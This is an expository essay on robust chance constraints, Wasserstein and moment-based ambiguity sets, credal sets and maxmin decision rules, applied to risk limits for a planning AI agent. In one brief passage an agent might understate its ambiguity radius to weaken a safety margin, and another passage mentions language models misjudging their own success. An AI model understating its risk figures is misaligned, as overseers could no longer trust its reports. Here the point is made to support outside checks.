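A regulator can check a bank's VaR estimate by counting exceptions for a year. An outside reviewer can examine the reasoning behind a developer's estimate of catastrophic harm, but nobody can backtest that estimate, because a single exception would be the catastrophe.

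## How much caution do moment-based and Wasserstein sets add?

A planner that can't trust a single estimate of the risk can instead require a plan to meet the limit under every distribution in a chosen set (the ambiguity set). The chance constraint then becomes

the highest value of P(harm given the plan), over all distributions P in the set, ≤ ε.

Operations researchers call this a distributionally robust chance constraint. How cautious it is depends on the set of distributions, which they usually build in one of two ways. A moment-based set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution close to a reference distribution, such as a record of past observations or the agent's own model.

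We can compare the two kinds of set on a simple problem in which a load, such as the wind on a crane, does harm if it exceeds a margin c. The load has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units. A larger margin is safer but costs more. If the load follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a margin of 2.33 keeps the risk at 1%, and one of 4.75 keeps it at one in a million.

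### When only the mean and variance are known

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the general approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For limits that must hold with high probability, they credit El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006). Delage and Ye (2010) studied the related problem of minimising the highest expected loss, and allowed for errors in the moments.

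For the load, the answer follows from Cantelli's inequality. Take any positive number a. Whenever the load is at least c, the quantity (load + a)² is at least (c + a)². Its average is 1 + a², because the load has mean 0 and variance 1. The load therefore reaches c with a probability of at most (1 + a²)/(c + a)². This bound is tightest when a = 1/c, which gives

P(load ≥ c) ≤ 1/(1 + c²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives the margin

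c = √((1 − ε)/ε).

The margin c is 9.95 for a risk limit ε of 1% and 1,000 for a limit of one in a million. No smaller margin is enough, because one distribution in the set reaches the bound exactly. Under that distribution, the load equals c with probability ε and −1/c otherwise. For a 1% limit, the load is 9.95 one time in a hundred and about −0.1 the rest of the time, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

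Few real loads take only two values. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment-based sets always include implausible distributions, because very different distributions can have the same moments. A planner can exclude some of these by adding information about the distribution's shape. If it must have a single peak, for example, the margins fall to about 6.6 and 667, though the second is still 140 times the Gaussian margin.

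### The cost of moving probability

One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance it moves. Moving 1% of the probability by 5 units gives a sum of 0.05, and so does shifting the whole distribution by 0.05 units. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around the original distribution contains both results.

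Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, turned the robust constraint into a condition that a planner can check directly. Their reference distribution gives each of N observations a probability of 1/N. In the worst case, the observations closest to the unsafe region move to its edge, nearest first, until the total movement, measured as probability times distance, reaches the radius. (They took this step from earlier work by two other teams.) A plan therefore meets the risk limit exactly when moving the nearest fraction ε of the observations into the unsafe region would require total movement of at least the radius.

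Suppose there are 1,000 measurements of the load, the risk limit is 1% and the Wasserstein radius is 0.01. If no load exceeds the margin c, the 1% of measurements nearest to c are the ten largest. If those ten average 2.7, moving them all to c shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 × (c − 2.7), which equals the radius when c is 3.7.

The average load in the worst fraction ε of cases is called the expected shortfall, or conditional value-at-risk. In general, then, the margin is approximately

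c = expected shortfall + radius/ε.

Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently derived a condition of this form. The formula is a conservative approximation because it subtracts an amount for loads that already exceed c, although these don't need to be moved. Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, give the exact margin for a ball around a Gaussian. With a 1% limit and a radius of 0.01, the exact margin is 3.662 and the approximation is 3.665. The difference is largest for very small radii. As the radius shrinks to zero, the exact margin falls to the Gaussian value of 2.33, but the approximation falls only to 2.67.

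The table gives the margins for a ball around a Gaussian. The order-2 rows use a different measure of distance, explained below.

| Distributions that must meet the limit | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 |
| All with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 9.95 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Order-1 ball, radius 0.01 | 3.7 | 104 | 10,005 |
| Order-1 ball, radius 0.05 | 7.7 | 504 | 50,005 |
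| Order-2 ball, radius 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Order-2 ball, radius 0.05 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 55 |

### Why the ranking reverses

At a risk threshold of 1%, the order-1 Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.01 adds much less margin than the moment-based set, but at a threshold of one in a million it requires ten times as much margin as that set.

The worst distribution in either set puts a small probability ε on a very large load. In the moment-based set, a load of c with probability ε adds about εc² to the variance, which is only 1, so c can't be much more than 1/√ε. In the order-1 Wasserstein ball, the same load uses about εc of the radius, so c can be as large as radius/ε. These two limits on c are equal when the radius is √ε. With the other terms included, the two sets require the same margin at a radius of 0.073 for a 1% limit and just under 0.001 for a one-in-a-million limit.

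A fixed radius therefore becomes a very weak restriction as the threshold falls. With a radius of 0.01 and a threshold of one in a million, the worst distribution includes loads of about 10,000, which raise its standard deviation to about 10. A planner who knows that the true standard deviation is 1 can rule that distribution out. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops practical methods for combining moment-based sets, Wasserstein balls and other sets in one model. If the model considers only distributions that are in both the moment-based set and the Wasserstein ball, the margin can't exceed the smaller of the margins that the two sets give separately, which is about 3.7 at 1% and 1,000 at one in a million.

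Physical limits can reduce the required margin even more. If the load could never exceed 20, a margin of 20 would be safe under any distribution, and the larger figures in the table would be irrelevant. Xie allows every conceivable outcome because this simplifies the mathematics, but acknowledges that it may make the constraint more conservative.

### Charging for the square of the distance

An order-2 Wasserstein distance charges for the square of the distance moved and takes the square root of the total. Moving probability ε over a distance d then costs d√ε, so a given radius allows it to move only as far as radius/√ε. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, give a reformulation for distances of any order. From it one can show that a margin of

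c = expected shortfall + radius/√ε

is always enough for an order-2 ball. The exact margin can be a little smaller. For a 1% limit and a radius of 0.01, it is 2.56 rather than 2.77.

As ε falls, the order-2 margin grows at the same rate as the moment-based margin, but it is multiplied by the radius. It therefore stays smaller until the radius approaches 1, which is one standard deviation.

A planner who gets these smaller margins by switching to order 2 and keeping the same radius is choosing less protection against rare extremes. The order-2 distance between two distributions is never less than the order-1 distance, and for rare extremes it can be far greater. For example, if one load is always −0.001 and another is 1,000 once in a million times and −0.001 otherwise, their order-1 distance is 0.001 but their order-2 distance is 1. A ball of radius 0.01 around the constant load therefore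 includes the second load under order 1 but not under order 2.

### What more data does

More data makes a Wasserstein ball smaller but leaves a moment-based set about the same size. With unlimited measurements of a Gaussian load, the planner would know the mean and variance exactly but would still need a margin of 9.95 standard deviations for a 1% limit, because the moment-based set would still contain the two-valued distribution. The radius of a Wasserstein ball around the data could shrink towards zero, and the margin towards 2.33. Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, found that their Wasserstein bound moved closer to the true value as the sample grew, while the moment-based bound stayed where it was. This held in all three of their applications, although their bounds were on an average result, not a probability of harm.

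A ball that contains the true distribution also removes the optimizer's curse, because any plan that meets the limit under every distribution in the ball meets it under the true one, however many plans the agent compared. Kuhn and colleagues cite the curse as one reason to use such sets.

This protection requires a lot of data. For a Gaussian load, the order-1 distance between N measurements and the true distribution averages about 1.3/√N, which is 0.04 for 1,000 measurements. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 17,000. Keeping the term radius/ε to one standard deviation requires a radius of ε, and therefore roughly 1.7/ε² measurements, or 1.7 trillion for a limit of one in a million. Testing a single fixed margin without a failure takes only about 3/ε trials, or three million, but the result doesn't apply to any other plan.

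### Choosing the radius

In theory, a formula can give a radius large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. The version that Xu and Burer describe assumes that the distribution's tails fall off faster than exponentially, which makes very large values extremely rare. A Gaussian load meets this condition, but a load whose extremes follow a power law, as the sizes of some natural disasters do, doesn't. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the extreme events that a strict risk limit is meant to control.

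Xu and Burer add that the theoretical radius is too conservative in practice, so they estimate a smaller one from the data:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a validation part, and repeat this many times.
2. For each candidate radius, compute the robust bound from each training part.
3. Count how often the bound holds in the corresponding validation part.
4. Choose a radius whose success rate matches the desired confidence.

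Xie likewise recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation. This works for averages and moderate thresholds. But for a limit of one in a million, each validation set would need millions of observations to distinguish an adequate radius from one slightly too small.

Calibration gets harder as the number of uncertain quantities grows. If a plan depends on m > 2 quantities, the distance between the data and the true distribution generally shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/m). Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one quantity and about a thousand times as much with ten. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) cites guarantees published by Gao that are intended to escape this "curse of dimensionality".

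The problem is easier if the ten quantities affect safety only through a single total load and the plan is fixed in advance. The planner then needs to cover only the distribution of that total, which is one-dimensional. But an agent that searches through plans changes how the quantities add up, and it may settle on a combination that looks safe only because of chance patterns in the data. To guard against that, it needs a radius that works for every combination it might choose.

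### Tails and outcomes nobody has seen

A mean and a variance contain little information about rare extremes, and these extremes can make both hard to estimate. Suppose the true load equals 1,000 once in a million times and −0.001 otherwise. A planner who takes 10,000 measurements has a 99% chance of seeing −0.001 every time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a moment-based set built from it requires almost no margin. An order-1 ball with a radius of 0.01 around the same data requires a margin of about 10,000, which is far more than needed but does prevent the harm.

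*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) also uses a Wasserstein ball for rare events instead of a moment-based set, because sparse data can't give reliable estimates of the moments. The ball protects plans against events that are missing from the data.

An alternative is to measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues explain that a chance constraint over such a set is equivalent to an ordinary one with a stricter threshold. For a Gaussian load and a divergence of at most 0.01, a limit of 1% becomes about 0.16%, and the margin is 2.95. But if the reference distribution is a list of observations, every distribution in the set gives zero probability to anything not on the list. The decision rule of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues had the same weakness. By contrast, *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric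 Likelihood Approximation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a Wasserstein ball with any radius above zero, some distribution gives an unseen outcome a positive probability. This probability decreases with the outcome's distance from the data.

Even so, a Wasserstein ball uses little information about the tail. With 1,000 measurements and a limit of one in a million, the smallest change that breaks the limit moves a thousandth of the weight of the largest measurement. The required margin is therefore that measurement plus radius/ε, and the other 999 measurements affect it only through the choice of radius. With a radius of 0.01, the data might contribute 3 or 4 to the margin, while the radius contributes 10,000.

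### The cost of computing, and of caution

Moment-based sets need little computation when a plan has to meet one linear requirement. The planner solves the same kind of problem as with a Gaussian, but replaces 2.33 with 9.95. Standard software does this quickly even with many variables. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* that, for a single requirement that is linear or of some more general kinds, limiting the highest expected shortfall is no more cautious than limiting the probability of harm. This is because, in the two-valued distribution, every load in the worst 1% of cases equals 9.95, so their average is 9.95 too.

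Checking a given plan against a Wasserstein ball around data is also easy if the distances to the unsafe region are known, because the planner only has to sort them. Finding the best plan is much harder. The exact method of Chen and colleagues needs a yes-or-no variable for every observation, but so does an ordinary chance constraint based on the same observations, so most of the difficulty comes from the chance constraint rather than the ball. Both problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

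An experiment with investment portfolios illustrates both drawbacks. In *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs*, Wang, Jiang and Shen (2026) looked for the cheapest portfolio of 50 assets whose return would reach a target with at least a given probability. The true returns were always between 0.8 and 1.5 per unit, but in 8 of the 100 observations they cut the returns to between 2% and 20% of their true values to imitate abnormal market conditions. The table gives the lowest cost, averaged over five random versions of the problem.

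| Radius | Cost with a 10% limit on missing the target | Cost with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 125.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.20 | 1,133.9 | 26.1 |

Quadrupling the radius makes the portfolio 26 times as expensive under the 10% limit, but only about three times as expensive under the 20% limit. The condition derived by Chen and colleagues explains the difference. With a 10% limit, moving the ten worst observations into failure must require a Wasserstein distance of at least the radius. The eight bad observations are already failing or close to it, so almost all of that distance has to come from the other two. With a 20% limit, it can come from twelve good observations.

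Someone who knew the true returns could have met the target for about 3 by buying slightly more than one unit of the cheapest asset. The rest of the cost comes from treating the bad observations as real and then allowing for something worse. If such markets can occur, the extra spending may be worthwhile, but the radius changes the cost far more than most planners would guess from a figure like 0.05 or 0.20.

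The exact method solved these problems in seconds, but when Wang and colleagues used 1,000 observations and five return targets that all had to be met together, it couldn't prove within an hour that any of its solutions was the best possible. Their approximate method took three to six seconds on average, and its portfolios cost no more on average than the best ones from the exact method. The most common approximation, which limits expected shortfall, is always safe but adds more caution. In the first experiment, with a 10% limit and a radius of 0.05, its portfolios cost 89.8 instead of 43.7.

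### What a calibrated radius leaves out

A radius calibrated from data covers the difference between a sample and the process that produced it, but not a change in that process. If a new fault gives the crane a 2% chance of a load of 5, the distribution moves by about 0.1, well outside a ball with a radius of 0.01, and the margin of 3.7 fails about 2% of the time. Some changes add less risk than their distance suggests. If the average load rises by half a standard deviation, the distribution moves by 50 times the radius, but a margin of 3.7 still keeps the risk below 0.1%. The margin is large enough for the most harmful change within the radius, and an even shift adds less risk for its distance because most of the loads it moves stay below the margin.

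A ball centered on the agent's own model instead of data inherits the model's errors. The hospital's agent puts the risk of losing records at 0.4% for plan A and 0.8% for plan B, when the true risks are 0.5% and 3%. If the distance between "records safe" and "records lost" is 1, the highest risk in the ball is the agent's estimate plus the radius. To include the true risk of plan B, the radius must be at least 2.2 percentage points, but that raises plan A's highest risk to 2.6% and rules out both plans. A radius of half a point happens to give the right answer, allowing plan A at 0.9% and blocking plan B at 1.3%. But this is the same as lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5%, and it would not have blocked plan B if the agent had put its risk at 0.4%.

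Calibration can't reveal the error, because simulated migrations only reproduce the model's own 0.8%, and calibrating on enough of them would give a tiny radius. A finer measure of distance might help, for example one that treats disks sharing a power supply as close to failing together. But its designer must know that the power supply matters, which is what the model leaves out.

The radius is also another number that the agent could understate. In the order-1 formula, lowering the radius by ε reduces the margin by one standard deviation. For a limit of one in a million, reporting a radius of 0.009 instead of 0.010 reduces the margin by 1,000 standard deviations. Later events are unlikely to show which figure was right, so the radius should come from someone who gains nothing by making it small.

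The set can add caution or reduce it, depending on how the constraint uses it. Shen and Jiang study an optimistic version of the constraint, which counts the limit as met if at least one distribution in the ball meets it. Kuhn and colleagues note that some learning algorithms use this kind of optimism to encourage exploration. For the Gaussian load, with a limit of 1% and a radius of 0.01, the optimistic version accepts a margin of 1.66, where the risk is 4.8% under the agent's own reference distribution.

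## What if no single probability is justified?

A Wasserstein ball needs a reference distribution, and a moment-based set needs a mean and a variance. For some harms, nobody has a good basis for choosing these. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. An agent that has to estimate the chance of a new kind of plan causing a new kind of harm may have the same problem.

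In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience what share of them will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone deciding whether to start a new kind of business has no such record. Economists now call cases like this, where no single probability is justified, Knightian uncertainty. In the same year, Keynes argued that some arguments have probabilities nobody can put a number on (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*).

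### Ellsberg's urn

Knight's distinction matters largely because people don't always act as though they had a definite probability in mind. Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and there are four possible bets on its color, all with the same prize.

| Bet | Winning marbles | Chance of winning |
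|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer "red" to "blue", and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. Let r, b and y be their probabilities for the three colours. No probabilities satisfy both preferences, because the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

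According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments have found this pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than people thought. The entry also mentions an alternative explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. People who offer bets often know something the other side doesn't, so subjects may be suspicious out of habit, even when nobody has rigged the urn. That habit would explain their choices without showing that those choices are reasonable.

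### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed representing such a state of belief by a set of probability distributions, which he called a credal set. For the urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability from 0 to 2/3. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while for red both are 1/3. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two figures as prices. Someone with this credal set would pay nothing for a ticket worth $90 if the marble is blue, and would want at least $60 to sell one.

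A set of probabilities, called a credal set, can show how much evidence supports an estimate. Suppose an agent puts the risk of each of two plans at 0.8%. It has seen the first plan fail 800 times in 100,000 runs, but its figure for the second is a best guess. A single probability doesn't show this difference. A credal set might run from 0.75% to 0.85% for the first plan and from 0 to 5% for the second.

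Defenders of single probabilities reply that the guess and the well-tested estimate respond differently to new evidence. If the guess carries as much weight as ten trials, one failure raises it to 9.8%, whereas one more failure hardly moves the well-tested estimate. That is true, but a 1% limit on the agent's current estimate still allows both plans, because it doesn't depend on how easily the estimate would change.

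Sets of probabilities also arise when an agent knows how likely each event is but not how the events are related. Suppose records disappear only if two disks both fail, and each disk has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.04%. If the disks always fail together, it is 2%, and if they never do, it is zero. An agent that knows only each disk's chance of failing has an upper probability of 2% and would have to refuse the plan under a 1% limit. The hospital's agent assumed independence, so it never considered the 2% figure.

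### Choosing by the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule for choosing with a credal set C. The agent values each option f at

the minimum, over all distributions P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

and picks the option with the highest value. If winning is worth 1, the red bet is worth 1/3, the blue bet 0, "red or yellow" 1/3 and "blue or yellow" 2/3. The rule therefore reproduces Ellsberg's choices.

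These choices violate the independence axiom, as the hospital agent's did when it avoided the inspection. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen bet or a bet on yellow. Choosing red is then equivalent to a 50% chance of a bet on "red or yellow" and otherwise nothing, and choosing blue is equivalent to the same chance of a bet on "blue or yellow". Both options include the same chance of a bet on yellow, so under the axiom anyone who prefers red to blue must also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

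Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken this axiom to certainty-independence, which requires a preference to survive such a mixture only when the added option pays the same whatever happens. A bet on yellow doesn't meet that condition. It pays only when the blue bet loses, so adding it removes the uncertainty from the blue bet and adds uncertainty to the red one. They also assume that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

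### The risk limit as an upper probability

With a credal set, the risk limit becomes

upper probability of harm given the plan ≤ ε.

This is the robust chance constraint from the crane example, and the ambiguity sets used there are credal sets that somebody has built by a formula. (Levi required credal sets to be convex, so that they contain every weighted average of their members. This makes no difference to the limit, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the highest of them.)

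It is harder to justify using a particular set of probability functions. One answer, which Elga quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, is that the set should contain every function "that the evidence does not exclude". A brief on AI risk from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. These bounds are secure because the person knows how many sides are still hidden, whereas an agent with a misspecified world model doesn't know how much its model leaves out.

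Another answer is to choose a set of distributions, such as a Wasserstein ball, that contains the true one with, say, 95% confidence, but that confidence depends on assumptions about the data. Designers could also collect estimates from people or models that disagree, but all of them may have made the same mistake, as the three language models often did when they forecast their own success.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if it had one particular set of probability distributions, but it doesn't show that the set is justified. An agent with reckless preferences could also satisfy the axioms, with a set that leaves out every distribution in which its plans do harm.

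### When the set forbids everything

A very wide set of probabilities can rule out every option, including doing nothing. Suppose estimates of the chance that plan A loses records run from 0.3% to 1.1%, and estimates for leaving the records on the old servers run from 0.2% to 3%. Both upper probabilities exceed the 1% limit, so the agent breaks the limit whatever it does.

The designer could have the agent choose the option with the lowest upper probability when nothing meets the limit. The agent would then carry out plan A. The designer could instead limit only the risk that the agent adds compared with doing nothing. That suits an agent whose inaction is harmless, but an agent in charge of failing servers could meet such a limit by letting them fail.

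Neither remedy helps if the set contains every possible distribution. The upper probability of harm is then 100% for every option, and experience can't lower it. Suppose a plan's risk is either 0.5% or 5%, and the set includes every probability from 0 to 100% that it is 5%. One distribution in the set assigns probability 100% to the 5% risk, so the upper probability of harm stays at 5% no matter how many runs succeed. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Levi discussed it in 1980.

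Walley accepted the result. He thought a model of complete ignorance was trivial and of little practical use, but that an agent can learn if it starts from a set just short of complete ignorance. If no member gives the 5% figure a probability above 99%, 145 runs without harm bring the upper probability below 1%. A cap of 99.99% requires 244 runs, and a cap of 99.9999% requires 344. The designer therefore has to exclude very little to make learning possible. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets. Another suggestion is to drop members that gave the observed evidence a very small probability. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, has the agent learn the credal set for each option.

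Nate Soares's blog post *Knightian uncertainty*, which rejects the maxmin rule, gives an extreme example of refusing everything. A tennis match is over, and an agent's credal set gives "Anabel won" every probability from 0 to 100%. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent chooses. Under the maxmin rule, the agent values a bet on either player as if that player had lost, so it declines. If it tossed a coin to choose the player, it would have an even chance of winning whichever probability in the set is correct, and it could accept. Still, a rule that needs a coin toss to accept such an offer is hard to recommend as common sense.

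### When looking makes the estimate worse

In the earlier building example, plan B loses records only if the power unit is faulty, which has a probability of 0.8%. Suppose the unit has a lamp that glows red or green. On some units red means faulty and green means sound, and on others the reverse. The agent knows only that red has a 30% to 70% chance of meaning faulty, and that what the colours mean is independent of whether the unit is faulty.

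| Chance that red means faulty | Risk before looking | Risk if the lamp is red | Risk if the lamp is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.34% | 1.85% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 0.8% | 1.85% | 0.34% |
| **Upper probability** | **0.8%** | **1.85%** | **1.85%** |

The upper probability is within the 1% limit before the agent looks and above it afterwards, whichever colour the agent sees. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the Bayesian rule, mentioned earlier, that free information is worth having.

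An agent with a single probability could also lose by looking at evidence, but at least one possible result would leave its estimate no higher than before. Here every result rules out plan B. If the limit applies to the agent's belief when it acts, looking at the lamp once reduces its reward by the full difference between the plans, which was 5 in the earlier example.

The philosopher Roger White took dilation as a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. He argued that if an agent knows its probability for a fault will run from 0.34% to 1.85% whatever it sees, it should already have that range. The usual reply is that no single member of the set behaves oddly. A member that puts the chance that red means faulty at 70% expects its estimate to rise if the lamp is red and fall if it is green, and these average out to 0.8%. The range is the same after red as after green, but different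 members give the highest probability in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the whole set represents the belief, and that its upper and lower probabilities leave information out. A risk limit, however, uses only the upper probability.

Another reply is that dilation may not be special to credal sets. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that under a much broader class of theories, agents can become less opinionated as they gather evidence. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines avoiding or reducing dilation by changing how the set responds to evidence or by allowing only sets that don't dilate.

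In the example, the agent could also check the lamp on a second unit of the same design, if there is one. Suppose this unit also has a 0.8% chance of being faulty, independently of the first. If both lamps are green, either both units are sound or both are faulty. Two faults are very unlikely, so the upper probability of a fault falls to about 0.015%. An agent that refused to look at the first lamp to avoid dilation could not reach this lower figure.

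The designers could instead apply the limit to the whole policy, using the set the agent has before it looks. "Look at the lamp, then carry out plan B" has a risk of 0.8% under every member, so the agent may look. This reading still has the gap described earlier, because it also lets the agent go ahead after discovering a fault.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

The maxmin rule can also lead an agent to make a plan and then drop it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose it holds the "red or yellow" bet. It would pay up to a third of the prize to exchange this for "blue or yellow", because that raises its guaranteed chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Then someone looks at the marble and truthfully announces that it isn't yellow. The new bet now wins only if the marble is blue, so its guaranteed chance of winning is 0. The old bet would win if the marble is red, so its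 guaranteed chance is still 1/3. The agent would now pay up to another third of the prize to change back, and so would pay twice to hold the bet it started with.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) prevent such reversals by allowing only rectangular sets. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for what the agent will observe with any members' probabilities for what follows each observation always gives a member of the set. An agent with such a set makes in advance the same choices it would make later.

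Making a set rectangular, however, may require adding members that contradict what the agent knows. In the lamp example, the risk after red is 1.85% under one member, and the risk after green is 1.85% under another. A rectangular set must also contain a distribution that combines the two, and under that distribution the risk is 1.85% before the agent looks. The agent would have to refuse plan B from the start, even though the risk was 0.8% under every original member.

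The same happens with the urn. If the agent will learn whether the marble is yellow, the probability of red in the smallest rectangular set ranges from 1/9 to 1, although exactly a third of the marbles are red. With this set, the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the beginning. It is consistent, but it no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain.

### The case for one sharp probability

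Elga argues that these troubles have no good solution and that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. He imagines offering an agent two bets on whether it will rain, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows all this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

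Suppose its probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%. On its own, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Elga considers how the agent might choose:

- If it may refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative, it may refuse both.
- If it uses the midpoint of 45%, it must value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. Evidence too vague to justify a probability of 45% can hardly justify that price.
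- If refusing bet A narrows its range to between 60% and 80%, it will accept bet B. But then it has changed its mind about the weather without learning anything about the weather.
- If it must plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A, its past choice constrains it even though the consequences of bet B are the same as if nobody had ever offered bet A. Elga makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of choices.

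Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the maxmin rule against Elga by pointing out that an agent following it can't refuse both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction. An agent that looks ahead will accept bet A, because it will then accept bet B as well, and the two together guarantee $5. If it refused bet A, it would also refuse bet B and get nothing.

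In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets, and point out that the maxmin rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. Levi had already accepted that a rational agent might refuse both bets in cases like this.

The replies answer the argument from sure gains, but Elga's objection to the midpoint also applies to the maxmin rule. An agent that follows this rule will pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket and sell it for no less than $80. If the evidence can't justify one exact price, it is hard to see how it could justify two. This matters for a risk limit because whether the top of the range is 0.9% or 1.1% decides whether the agent may act.

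*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* defends exact probabilities differently, arguing that not knowing how to find the right number doesn't mean that no number is right. That may be so, but an agent can't check a plan against a probability it has no way to find. The hospital has the same problem with the true frequency of lost records.

Soares objects that the maxmin rule isn't even cautious. In his example, an agent faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. In either box it can open drawer A or drawer B.

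| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

If the agent can't assign a probability to the boxes, the maxmin rule assumes box 1 and picks drawer A, because $3 is more than $2. The agent then loses $1,000 99% of the time. The rule protects against uncertainty about the box, but it doesn't limit the risk the agent takes on the known odds inside it. A limit on the upper probability of harm does. If the harm is losing $1,000, that probability is 99% for drawer A, so the agent must open drawer B.

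Soares would put the caution into the utilities instead, by giving a bad outcome a utility low enough that the agent avoids it. This works if the probabilities are roughly right. Suppose the hospital's agent puts the risk of losing records at 0.4% for plan A and 0.8% for plan B, and the accurate penalty for losing them is 400. To make the agent choose plan A, the designers would have to set the penalty above 1,250. They could work out that figure only if they already knew how wrong the agent's estimates were, and no penalty would help if the agent thought plan B had no risk.

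He also complains that a maxmin agent treats part of its uncertainty as if an enemy controlled it, even after long experience of ordinary luck, while a Bayesian becomes defensive only when it has evidence of an enemy. He imagines asking the maxmin agent why it isn't rich. That question is fair for an agent that makes many small bets, but it has less force when the harm is rare and irreversible, because an agent that ignores the danger can do better than a careful one for a long time.

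### What a prior does to a 1% limit

A credal set can be reduced to a single probability by giving each member a weight and averaging. As with the committee described earlier, the average can meet a limit that the highest estimate breaks. Suppose the set for plan B has two members, one with a risk of 0.5% and a weight of 81%, and the other with a risk of 3% and a weight of 19%. The average is 0.975%, so plan B passes a 1% limit. A plan would pass even if a theory with a weight of 0.9% implied that it was certain to do harm, as long as all the other theories implied that it was harmless.

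If the weights are right, the average is all that a hospital carrying out the plan once needs, because its chance of losing records really is 0.975%. But the average can mislead someone responsible for many hospitals. Suppose a hundred of them carry out plan B with the same agent. If each had an independent 0.975% risk, the chance of six or more losing records would be about 0.05%. But if the 3% theory is true, it is true for all of them, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 1.5%, roughly thirty times as high. The expected number of losses is just under one in both cases. A designer who wrote the limit to prevent widespread failures would therefore want to know about the 3% theory, which the average doesn't show.

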